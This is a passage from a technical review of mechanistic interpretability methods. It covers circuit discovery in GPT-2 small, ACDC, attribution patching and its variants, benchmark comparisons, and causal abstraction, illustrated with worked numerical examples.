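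Wang and colleagues also worked out what kind of signal the S-inhibition heads send. It could identify the repeated name itself or the position where the name first stood. They patched in outputs from altered prompts that reversed either piece of information or replaced the name with an unrelated one. The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 when the name is unrelated. With both reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The signal therefore mostly identifies a position in the sentence. This description is far more specific than an importance score, although the researchers didn't work out how the heads encode the position.

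### Tests of the circuit

Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit left a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. But faithfulness alone is not enough to choose this circuit over a much smaller one. Wang and colleagues tested a "naive" circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads, leaving 13 of the 26 heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the larger circuit.

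The argument for the larger circuit is that it is more complete, in the older sense that it should behave like the model when any set of heads is removed from both. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the naive circuit did clearly worse. They then searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time. Some of these sets opened a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the original 3.56, and the naive circuit did about as badly. The sets mixed heads from several classes, so they revealed little about what the circuit lacks.

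The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Because heads can compensate for one another, researchers may remove some of the others before testing a given head. For instance, with the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 8.10 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, meaning that its removal changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's. This is a weak requirement, and two of the backup heads barely met it, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41.

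A prediction about new prompts provided more persuasive evidence. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" and found that the model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the description of the circuit doesn't cover.

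The circuit also contains no neurons. These tests left all MLP layers intact, and the model needs them. Ablating the first reverses the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the later ones together lowers it to −1.1. Removing any one later layer has little effect, which suggests that the later layers' contribution is spread out or redundant. What the neurons do for this task remained unknown, so the circuit explains how information moves between positions but not how the MLP layers transform it.

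### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues observed that this study and several similar ones had followed the same procedure. The researchers chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decided which units to treat as nodes, and then patched repeatedly to remove whatever did not matter. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates the last step.

It measures how far a subgraph H departs from the full model G by the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token *t*:

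D(G‖H) = Σₜ p_G(*t*) × log(p_G(*t*) / p_H(*t*))

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. To compute p_H, the researcher runs the model on the original prompt, but every edge missing from H carries its value from the counterfactual prompt. The algorithm needs a threshold τ and works as follows:

1. Start with H equal to the full graph, at the output node.
2. Take one edge that leads into the current node and remove it provisionally.
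3. If D rises by less than τ, leave the edge out. Otherwise restore it.
4. When all edges into the node are done, move to the next node towards the input.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and D is currently 0.10. If removing an edge raises D to 0.12, the algorithm removes it. If removing the next edge would raise D to 0.30, the algorithm keeps it. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase D but not the total increase, so small increases can add up.

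Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence to the logit difference partly because a subgraph can score higher than the full model on the logit difference, in which case it performs the task but no longer describes the model. An early version of their method, which maximised the logit difference, at one point reached 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the manual circuit.

ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found a circuit for this task by hand, and it included several late MLP layers. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in the manual circuit, so ACDC found about a quarter of them.

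On the name task, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26, in a run with 50 prompts from a single template. The run took 8 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU, with a simplified graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges in the detailed graph sometimes took several hours. The computation needed grows with the size of the model because, as Barez and colleagues note, ACDC has to run the model separately for every edge it tests. Later methods avoid these separate runs by estimating the effect of each edge from gradients.

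The nine heads did not include the negative heads, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they included previous-token heads. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative heads, along with others that are not in the manual circuit.

Results also depended heavily on the metric. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges of each manually identified circuit from all other edges across many thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. On the name task, ACDC scored 0.87 when it minimised KL divergence and 0.59 when it used the logit difference. On the number task, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the task's own metric. Yet the run that found the 68 edges used the task's own metric, so that result comes from one favourable setting of a method that often did worse.

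Agreement with a manual circuit is also an imperfect standard. As Conmy and colleagues point out, the researchers who identified the circuit may have included unnecessary edges or missed important ones. Manual circuits are now public knowledge, so an AI agent that appears to rediscover the name circuit may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the main parts of that circuit, although it wrongly attributes the work to Anthropic.

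### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation measures what happens when a component is missing, which doesn't always show what the component does when it is present. For example, the backup heads compensate when a researcher ablates the name movers, but only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this compensation, because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so rewards redundancy.

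*The Hydra Effect* ruled out dropout as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. On 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, the researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit from removing that layer's contribution while holding later layers' outputs fixed. The total effect also includes how later layers respond to the removal.

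For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though later layers lost an input they rely on. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was removed, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributes 2 logits lowers the answer's logit by only about 0.6.

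The experiment tested whole layers, so it can't show which heads compensate. It is also unclear why a model would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in use. The researchers conjecture that training may occasionally break components, but they did not test this.

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, is a problem for any pipeline that selects components by ablation. The pipeline may discard a component that contributes heavily to the intact model's output. According to *The Hydra Effect*, compensation is usually partial, so ablation still gives some signal. Measuring direct effects helps with late components but not with early ones, which act almost entirely through later layers. Researchers therefore need both measurements.

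ACDC has a related weakness. When either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC drops whichever it tests first, because removing that edge alone doesn't change the answer. It then keeps the other edge, which has become indispensable. The resulting circuit therefore contains only one of the two mechanisms.

Wang and colleagues counted the backup heads as part of the circuit, although these heads contribute little until another component fails. Including them is reasonable if the circuit is meant to predict how the model responds to damage, but the smaller circuit without them may better describe how the intact model picks a name.

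### How the ablation shapes the score

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. The papers differed in the size of the units, the replacement value, the token positions affected, and whether they ablated nodes or connections. They also differed in whether they ablated the circuit or everything else, and in whether they removed information from a normal run or restored it to a corrupted one.

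These choices account for the wide range of scores that Miller and colleagues obtained for the name circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, even though this version matches the original hypothesis most closely. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position, and also when they used values from other prompts instead of averages. The circuit scored higher on prompts in which the subject comes first than on those in which it comes second.

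A circuit's score even depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

The scores are still meaningful. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation removes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes must include the parts that work this out. Mean ablation over the three-name prompts leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Some choices do have a correct answer. For example, a researcher who describes a circuit as a set of connections should test it by ablating connections.

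The same point explains some of ACDC's apparent failures. Conmy and colleagues had tried ACDC and two other search methods on tiny transformers with known algorithms. All three methods ablated with values from other inputs, but the reference circuits listed the edges that matter under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues adapted the other two methods to work on edges, as ACDC already did, and matched the type of ablation, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. A circuit's agreement with a reference circuit can therefore be misleading when the two come from different kinds of ablation.

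### Evidence for a circuit claim

In their survey, Barez and colleagues argue that no single score is enough and propose five dimensions of evaluation. They ask researchers to report all five, along with failures and comparisons with simpler baselines. The name circuit predates the framework, but much of the evidence already exists:

| Dimension | Question for a circuit | The name circuit |
|---|---|---|
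| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the measured effects of interventions? | The scores come from interventions in the first place |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the circuit account for, and on how many prompts? | Good on average, poor on many single prompts |
| Stability | Do the findings hold across random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | The score changes with the order of the names |
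| Causal validity | Is the circuit necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Mostly sufficient, with doubts about the rest |
| Human interpretability | Can people predict or repair the model better with the explanation? | One successful prediction, no study with users |

"Completeness" has yet another meaning here, and a higher value is better. Causal validity is the most demanding dimension for a circuit. For a set of components S, with m as the average logit difference, the scores are:

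necessity = 1 − m(M∖S) / m(M)

sufficiency = m(S) / m(M)

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / Σ |effect on each behaviour tested|

The sum in the last formula includes the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Barez and colleagues also want the necessity and sufficiency scores compared with those of an equal number of random components. For example, preserving 80% of a behaviour is weak evidence for a circuit if a random set of the same size preserves 75%.

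The full name circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87. Ablating its three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, which gives them a necessity of 0.05. Self-repair distorts this measure as well, making the heads that normally write the answer appear almost unnecessary. The circuit's specificity is also doubtful, because Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affect predictions on repeated sequences of random tokens.

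Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They describe their metrics as a starting point and concede that a full evaluation may be impractical for large studies. Their formulas also don't specify the replacement values for ablations, so two groups following the same protocol could choose different values and disagree about a circuit. Miller and colleagues' advice to state the exact procedure and the exact task it tests is still needed alongside the framework.

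## Attribution scores for neurons and connections, 2023–2026

Attribution scores use gradients to estimate the effects that a search such as ACDC measures one connection at a time. A few passes through the network are enough to score every unit and connection at once, but the estimates can be badly wrong with no sign of the error in the scores.

### From pixels to hidden units

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. After a forward pass (an ordinary run of the network), a backward pass works from the output to the input and computes this gradient for every activation.

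Researchers first used gradients to measure how much each pixel or word affected a model's output. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) traces the main steps. Early saliency maps shaded each pixel by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value estimates how much the pixel contributed. Both scores are noisy in deep networks, so later methods averaged the gradient over many versions of the input. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input.

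By 2018, researchers had extended integrated gradients from inputs to single neurons. The decisive step for language models was using gradients to predict the results of patching.

### Attribution patching

Let m be the measure of the behaviour, such as a logit difference. Let *a* be a unit's activation on the original prompt and *a′* its activation on the counterfactual one. Patching the unit changes the measure by

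m(*a′*) − m(*a*)

If the measure were a straight-line function of the activation, its gradient at *a* would be enough to calculate m(*a′*):

m(*a′*) ≈ m(*a*) + (*a′* − *a*) × ∂m/∂*a*

Subtracting m(*a*) gives the attribution patching score:

score = (*a′* − *a*) × ∂m/∂*a*

For a component whose output is a vector, such as an attention head, the score is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the activations, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives all the gradients, so three passes score every unit in the model for that pair of prompts.

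Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, credit the method to Nanda and to Syed, Rager and Conmy, who applied it to edges. Edge attribution patching relies on the fact that components add their outputs to the residual stream. If a later component *v* received the counterfactual output of an earlier component *u*, and everything else stayed the same, *v*'s input would change by exactly *u′* − *u*. The estimated effect on the behaviour is then

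edge score = (*u′* − *u*) · ∂m/∂(input of *v*)

where the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and summing. The same three passes supply all the numbers, so scoring the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small takes only some extra multiplication.

### An example with three answers

The approximation fails when the gradient changes between the two activations. Suppose a unit has activation 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, and the output is max(0, 3*a* − 3). The output is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, so patching lowers it by 3. The methods estimate this drop as follows:

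| Method | Gradient | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradient at the original prompt | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the counterfactual prompt | 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 on average | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

At *a* = 2 the output rises by 3 for each unit of activation, but below *a* = 1 it is flat. Integrated gradients accounts for this because it uses the gradient along the whole path from 0 to 2, which is 0 for the first half and 3 for the second. For a single activation the result is always exact, since adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change.

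In practice, researchers compute the gradient at only a few points. With five evenly spaced points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the average gradient is 1.8 and the estimate is 3.6. With ten points, the estimate is 3.0.

The exactness does not carry over to several units changed together. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses the function *a* + *b* − *ab* as a toy model. If *a* and *b* are two units that are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, the original output is 1. Patching either unit alone leaves the output at 1, so the correct score for each is 0, which is also what integrated gradients gives when applied to one unit at a time. But patching both lowers the output to 0, so anyone who added up the two scores would wrongly conclude that the pair didn't matter.

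One can instead move both activations from 0 to 1 together, which gives each unit a score of ½, so the scores add up to the true joint change of 1. Attribution papers call this property completeness or conservation, and the second name avoids confusion with the completeness of a circuit. However, a score of ½ wrongly implies here that patching one unit alone will change the output. No single number per unit can predict both the separate and the joint effects.

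The versions in use also differ in what they move. IG-activations, from Marks and colleagues, moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time. IG-inputs, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, moves the token vectors at the start of the model, and all later activations change as a result. It takes less compute because the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of layers. Arora and colleagues point out that IG-inputs is also approximate, because it averages the gradient over the steps and then multiplies by the unit's total change, which is accurate only if the activation changes at a steady rate. If the unit in the example stays at 0 for the first half of the steps and then rises to 2, its gradient is 3 only in the last quarter, so the average is 0.75 and the score is 1.5 instead of 3. An older measure, conductance, avoids this error by multiplying the gradient at each step by the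 unit's change during that step.

### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, takes a different approach. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit's share, or relevance, goes to the units that feed it in proportion to what they contributed, under rules that aim to keep the total constant. One can write a unit's relevance as its activation times a coefficient ρ, which takes the place of the gradient. RelP ("relevance patching") puts this coefficient into the attribution patching formula:

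RelP score = (*a′* − *a*) × ρ

In a transformer, one obtains ρ by changing how the backward pass treats four kinds of operation. The forward pass stays the same.

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream | The divisor is a constant |
| Activation function, such as GELU or SiLU | The output is the input times a constant |
| Attention | The attention weights are constants |
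| Multiplication of two signals, as in gated MLP layers | Each signal receives half of the usual gradient |

The constants are set to their values on the prompt under study. Normalisation shows why freezing helps. Doubling the whole residual stream leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the sum of each coordinate times its ordinary gradient is close to zero. Nearly all the relevance disappears there, although the information passes through. Freezing the divisor makes the operation linear and preserves the total.

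The halving rule corrects for double counting. If a neuron multiplies two signals that both equal *x*, its output is *x*². At *x* = 2, the output is 4 and the gradient is also 4, so activation times gradient gives 2 × 4 = 8, twice the correct total. Arora and colleagues prove that the same doubling happens in every gated MLP layer once its activation function is frozen, and that halving the gradient removes it.

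Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task, in eight models. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and computed how well the estimates from RelP and attribution patching correlated with the measured effects. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. On subject–verb agreement, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, while using only as much compute as ordinary attribution patching.

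These correlations are for whole component outputs on one task, so they don't establish that RelP is equally accurate for single neurons. Freezing doesn't make RelP exact either. In the earlier example, RelP also gives 6 because it treats max(0, ·) as multiplication by 1 at *a* = 2. The missing −3 comes from the constant in 3*a* − 3.

Freezing attention weights stops relevance from flowing through a head's queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. In the name circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so a score that treats attention as fixed leaves out this effect.

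### Direct and total effects along an edge

A score for the connection between two neurons can include or exclude routes that pass through other neurons. Suppose raising neuron A by 1 raises neuron B by 2 directly, but also raises a neuron M between them, which lowers B by 3. The direct effect of A on B is 2, and the total effect is −1. If a circuit diagram labeled the edge from A to B with the total effect and also had edges from A to M and from M to B, it would count the route through M twice.

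Arora and colleagues obtain direct effects by blocking the gradient in all MLP layers between the two neurons. They then convert the edge score into a share of the final output:

flow = (edge score / target's activation) × target's own score

If a source accounts for 1.5 of a target's activation of 3, and the target contributes 4 to the output, the flow along the edge is 2. To test the edges, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on the subject–verb task and removed the weakest connections among them. Direct effects retained over 80% of the behaviour with about 100,000 edges, and did better than total effects or integrated gradients. That is still far too many edges for a person to read, even though the task only involves choosing between two forms of a verb.

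### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most attribution papers use their own tasks and metrics, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to standardise both. It covers the name task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers.

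Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. If f(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share *k* of all edges, the main metric is

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(*k*)| d*k*

This "circuit–model distance" is 0 when circuits of every size behave like the full model. A companion metric, CPR, is the area under f(*k*), so circuits that perform the task well score highly even if they outperform the model. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit for the name task. On that model, they measure how well a method ranks true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

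| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Name task, Qwen (CMD) | Colour questions, Qwen (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Same, with IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Same, with IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
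| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The most surprising result is that the attribution methods beat exact patching by a wide margin in three of the four columns, even though they are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because exact patching was so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. They also note that even a perfect measurement of each edge by itself may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together, as with *a* and *b*. This second explanation can't fully explain the result, because the attribution methods also score edges separately. The learned mask, which accounts for many edges at once, wasn't the best method either.

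Mueller and colleagues rank edge attribution with IG-inputs first overall, but its lead over plain edge attribution patching on CMD is small, with averages of about 0.07 and 0.08 across the eleven combinations of model and task. Arora and colleagues later added RelP for Llama, where its average of 0.08 ties with plain edge attribution patching. They describe RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark, which these figures don't support.

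CMD is also a poor measure of very small circuits. The integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so the smallest 1% accounts for only 1% of its range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 5% of the edges and everything with more would score about 0.05, better than many of the benchmark's results. The smallest nodes are heads and MLP layers, so these rankings are weak evidence of which method is best for neurons.

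Later entries improved how researchers combine and select scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several methods, which raised CPR on GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for IG-inputs alone. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some edges score positively on some prompts and negatively on others, so they resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They also made other changes to the selection step. Their method matched or beat the strongest baselines in many settings but failed on Llama's colour questions, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching. An entry by Brunello and colleagues that scored whole paths did well on GPT-2 small (0.02) and badly on Qwen (0.57).

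### Neurons that contribute together

A list of scores treats neurons as independent, although many of them may matter only in combination. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, look for groups of neurons that contribute to the output on the same inputs. Their method, CODEC, works as follows on the image classifier ResNet-50:

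1. For each of 50,000 photographs, use integrated gradients to score every neuron's contribution to the logit of the top class, and sum over positions in the image.
2. Collect the scores of one layer in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each image.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on this table. This second network learns to rebuild each column as a weighted sum of a few recurring patterns, called modes.
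4. Find the mode that best tracks a class, and remove or keep the neurons with the largest weights in it.

Researchers more often train such autoencoders on activations, which differ from contributions because a very active neuron may have no effect on the output, or may lower it. Melander and colleagues found that, at every layer, fewer neurons had large contributions than large activations. In early layers, neurons that strongly raised the top logit at some positions also tended to strongly lower it at others. This link weakened in later layers.

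The modes were also useful for intervening on the network. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of a layer's neurons, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When only the chosen neurons were kept, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across the 1,000 classes, modes built from contributions identified such neurons more reliably than modes built from activations. Some modes correspond to parts of objects. Two that track the class "violin" respond to things such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes.

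CODEC analyses each layer separately, so it doesn't show how modes in one layer produce modes in the next. The published modes use only positive contributions, which leaves out neurons that work by suppressing wrong answers. The interventions were less effective in a vision transformer than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues studied only how the computation scales for language models.

### Scoring whole pathways

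Liu and colleagues, from the same Stanford laboratory, score complete routes from input to output. By the chain rule, the effect of an input on the output is a sum over all routes between them, and the term for each route is the product of the gradients along it. The contribution of a path through units *i*₀, *i*₁, …, *i*_L is this product, added up as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value:

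C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) × … × (∂A₁/∂A₀) × (∂A₀/∂α) dα

Here A_l is the activation of the path's unit in layer *l*, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Lu and colleagues defined an equivalent quantity in 2020. Liu and colleagues add a proof that the scores are consistent at every level. Summing the scores over all paths through a neuron gives its conductance, and summing them over all paths gives the total change in the output.

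In their toy model, *a* and *b* each raise the output directly and lower it through a shared unit that supplies the product *ab*. With both inputs at 1, patching and path contribution give these results:

| Path | Path contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b*, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a*, through the product | −½ | −1 | 0 |
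| *b*, through the product | −½ | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only the path contributions add up to the output, which is 1. Removing one path at a time counts the product twice, and keeping only one at a time leaves it out. In this example, though not in every network, a path's contribution equals its average patching effect over all combinations of the other paths being present or absent.

Path scores can also explain why an active neuron seems to do nothing. Liu and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron in the first layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The 16,384 paths from this neuron to the output included strong positive and strong negative ones that nearly cancelled, so a researcher relying on a neuron-level score would have discarded the neuron.

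The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so nobody can score them all. Liu and colleagues instead build paths one unit at a time and compute an upper limit on how strong any completion of a partial path could be. They always extend the partial path with the highest limit. Once a finished path scores higher than every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can be stronger. This search found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop.

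Liu and colleagues conclude that computation is sparser in paths than in neurons. In the three-layer network, less than 0.1% of the paths account for half of the output, compared with nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. But the network has over a billion paths, so 0.1% is more than a million paths, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons. The method is also hard to apply to larger models, since just storing the gradients between two sets of neurons in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. Liu and colleagues did not apply it to language models.

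### What still needs an intervention

An attribution score estimates how strongly the output responds to a unit or connection, relative to a chosen baseline. This is enough to rank millions of candidates. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) use scores this way to study self-driving models in *Driving the Wrong Way*. They first apply attribution patching to all the learned features in one layer. They then select the highest-scoring features, twice as many as they want in the final circuit, patch each one individually, and keep those with a large measured effect.

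This second step catches units whose scores are too high, such as the score of 6 in the worked example, but misses units whose scores are too low, because they never reach it. For example, a unit with a gradient of 0 at the chosen prompt is dropped even if patching it would change the answer. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by also patching a random sample of low-scoring units.

Patching the survivors one by one doesn't test the circuit as a whole, because it can miss joint effects like that of *a* and *b*. A researcher still has to measure the circuit's faithfulness and completeness by ablating many units together. Each test takes only one run per prompt, so replacing these tests with attribution would save little compute.

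## Matching the stages to the task and to human reasoning, 2021–2026

Attribution scores and patching work on any behaviour that a researcher can measure, whether or not anyone knows what the behaviour requires. But to describe what the selected parts do, a researcher needs some idea of what the network might be computing. Many researchers therefore list the intermediate results that a solution to the task would need, then look for them inside the network. This focuses the search, but the network may solve the task in a way that no person would. A flexible enough search can also find the expected results in a network that doesn't compute them.

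### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers should adopt them. They use a cash register as an example, and they also show how claims about a language model differ by level:

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
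|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute? | Addition | It completes sentences grammatically |
| Algorithmic | With what representations and steps? | Decimal digits, added from the right, with carrying | It finds the subject, determines its number and picks the matching verb form |
| Implementation | Which physical parts do this? | Gears or a silicon chip | A set of neurons encodes the subject's number |

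An answer at one level does not determine the answers at the others. A register that adds correctly could use either binary or decimal digits. Conversely, biologists have mapped every neuron and connection of the worm *C. elegans*, but this map alone did not explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

In an interpretability pipeline, finding and connecting the important units belongs to the implementation level, and describing what they do together belongs to the algorithmic level. Choosing and defining the task belongs to the computational level, which He and colleagues consider neglected. Their example is deception. Before searching for the neurons behind it, researchers would have to define what counts as lying for an AI system, and which inputs and internal states determine whether the system lies. Without this definition, a search might find only neurons that respond to false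 statements.

### Factual recall, level by level

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They add a level between algorithm and implementation for "primitives", the basic operations that make up a system's algorithms. Their running example is factual recall, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

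At the computational level, they define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The input is a subject and a relation, and the output must be an attribute that completes a triple in a fixed set of facts. This definition helps separate a model's behaviour from the ability behind it. For example, a model may appear to distinguish animals from objects when it only distinguishes the backgrounds of the photographs.

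At the algorithmic level, they propose that the model scores every possible answer by its association with the subject, with the relation, and with the two together. It then combines the scores and outputs the highest. With invented scores, and addition as the way of combining them, this might look as follows:

| Candidate | From "France" | From "capital" | From both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
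| Paris | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| euro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The proposed primitive is a key–value memory, a collection of paired vectors in which each key detects a pattern and its value supplies the associated information. At the implementation level, either an MLP layer or an attention layer can serve as this memory. In an MLP layer, each neuron's incoming weights are a key and its outgoing weights are the value.

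These levels constrain one another. The algorithm implies that some neurons respond to "France" and have outgoing weights that raise the scores of things associated with France. A researcher can look for these neurons at the token position of "France" instead of testing the whole model. The lower levels also constrain the higher ones. If the attributes emerge somewhere else, or if a transformer can't carry out the proposed operation, the algorithm has to change. The task definition may have to change too, because transformers can't solve some computational problems.

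Vilas and colleagues use this to criticise studies that locate an important component and stop there. For example, researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but intervening on those layers did not edit the facts as expected. A step-by-step account might have described the layers' role more accurately, though this is speculation. Vilas and colleagues assembled this illustration from earlier findings rather than running a new experiment.

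A good explanation should pass demanding tests. When a model fails to recall a fact, for example, the explanation should show whether the training data never contained the fact or the prompt was worded unusually. Vilas and colleagues also ask for "severe" tests, which would probably show that a proposed mechanism is wrong if the network did not have it.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns a proposed algorithm into predictions about patching. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the method, which works as follows:

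1. Write an algorithm that a person can read, with named variables for its intermediate results.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network, such as a set of neurons.
3. Choose two inputs, the base and the source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it would have on the source, and note the output.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the corresponding part with its activations from the source.
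5. Check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and for every variable.

Step 4 is ordinary patching, but the algorithm also predicts the exact output. Most patching experiments only measure whether the output moves towards the other answer.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that it first computes *x* + *y* at some location L and then adds *z*. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input be (4, 5, 6). After the source's value at L replaces the base's, the hypothesized algorithm adds 4 + 5 from the source to 3 from the base and outputs 12. If the network still outputs 6, the hypothesis is wrong.

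An output of 12 would not be enough to confirm it. Each number in this source is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any two of them gives 12. A second source, (4, 7, 1), separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 14 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 7 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 9 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 12 |
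| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

For this reason, the strict definition requires a match for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of swaps in which the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

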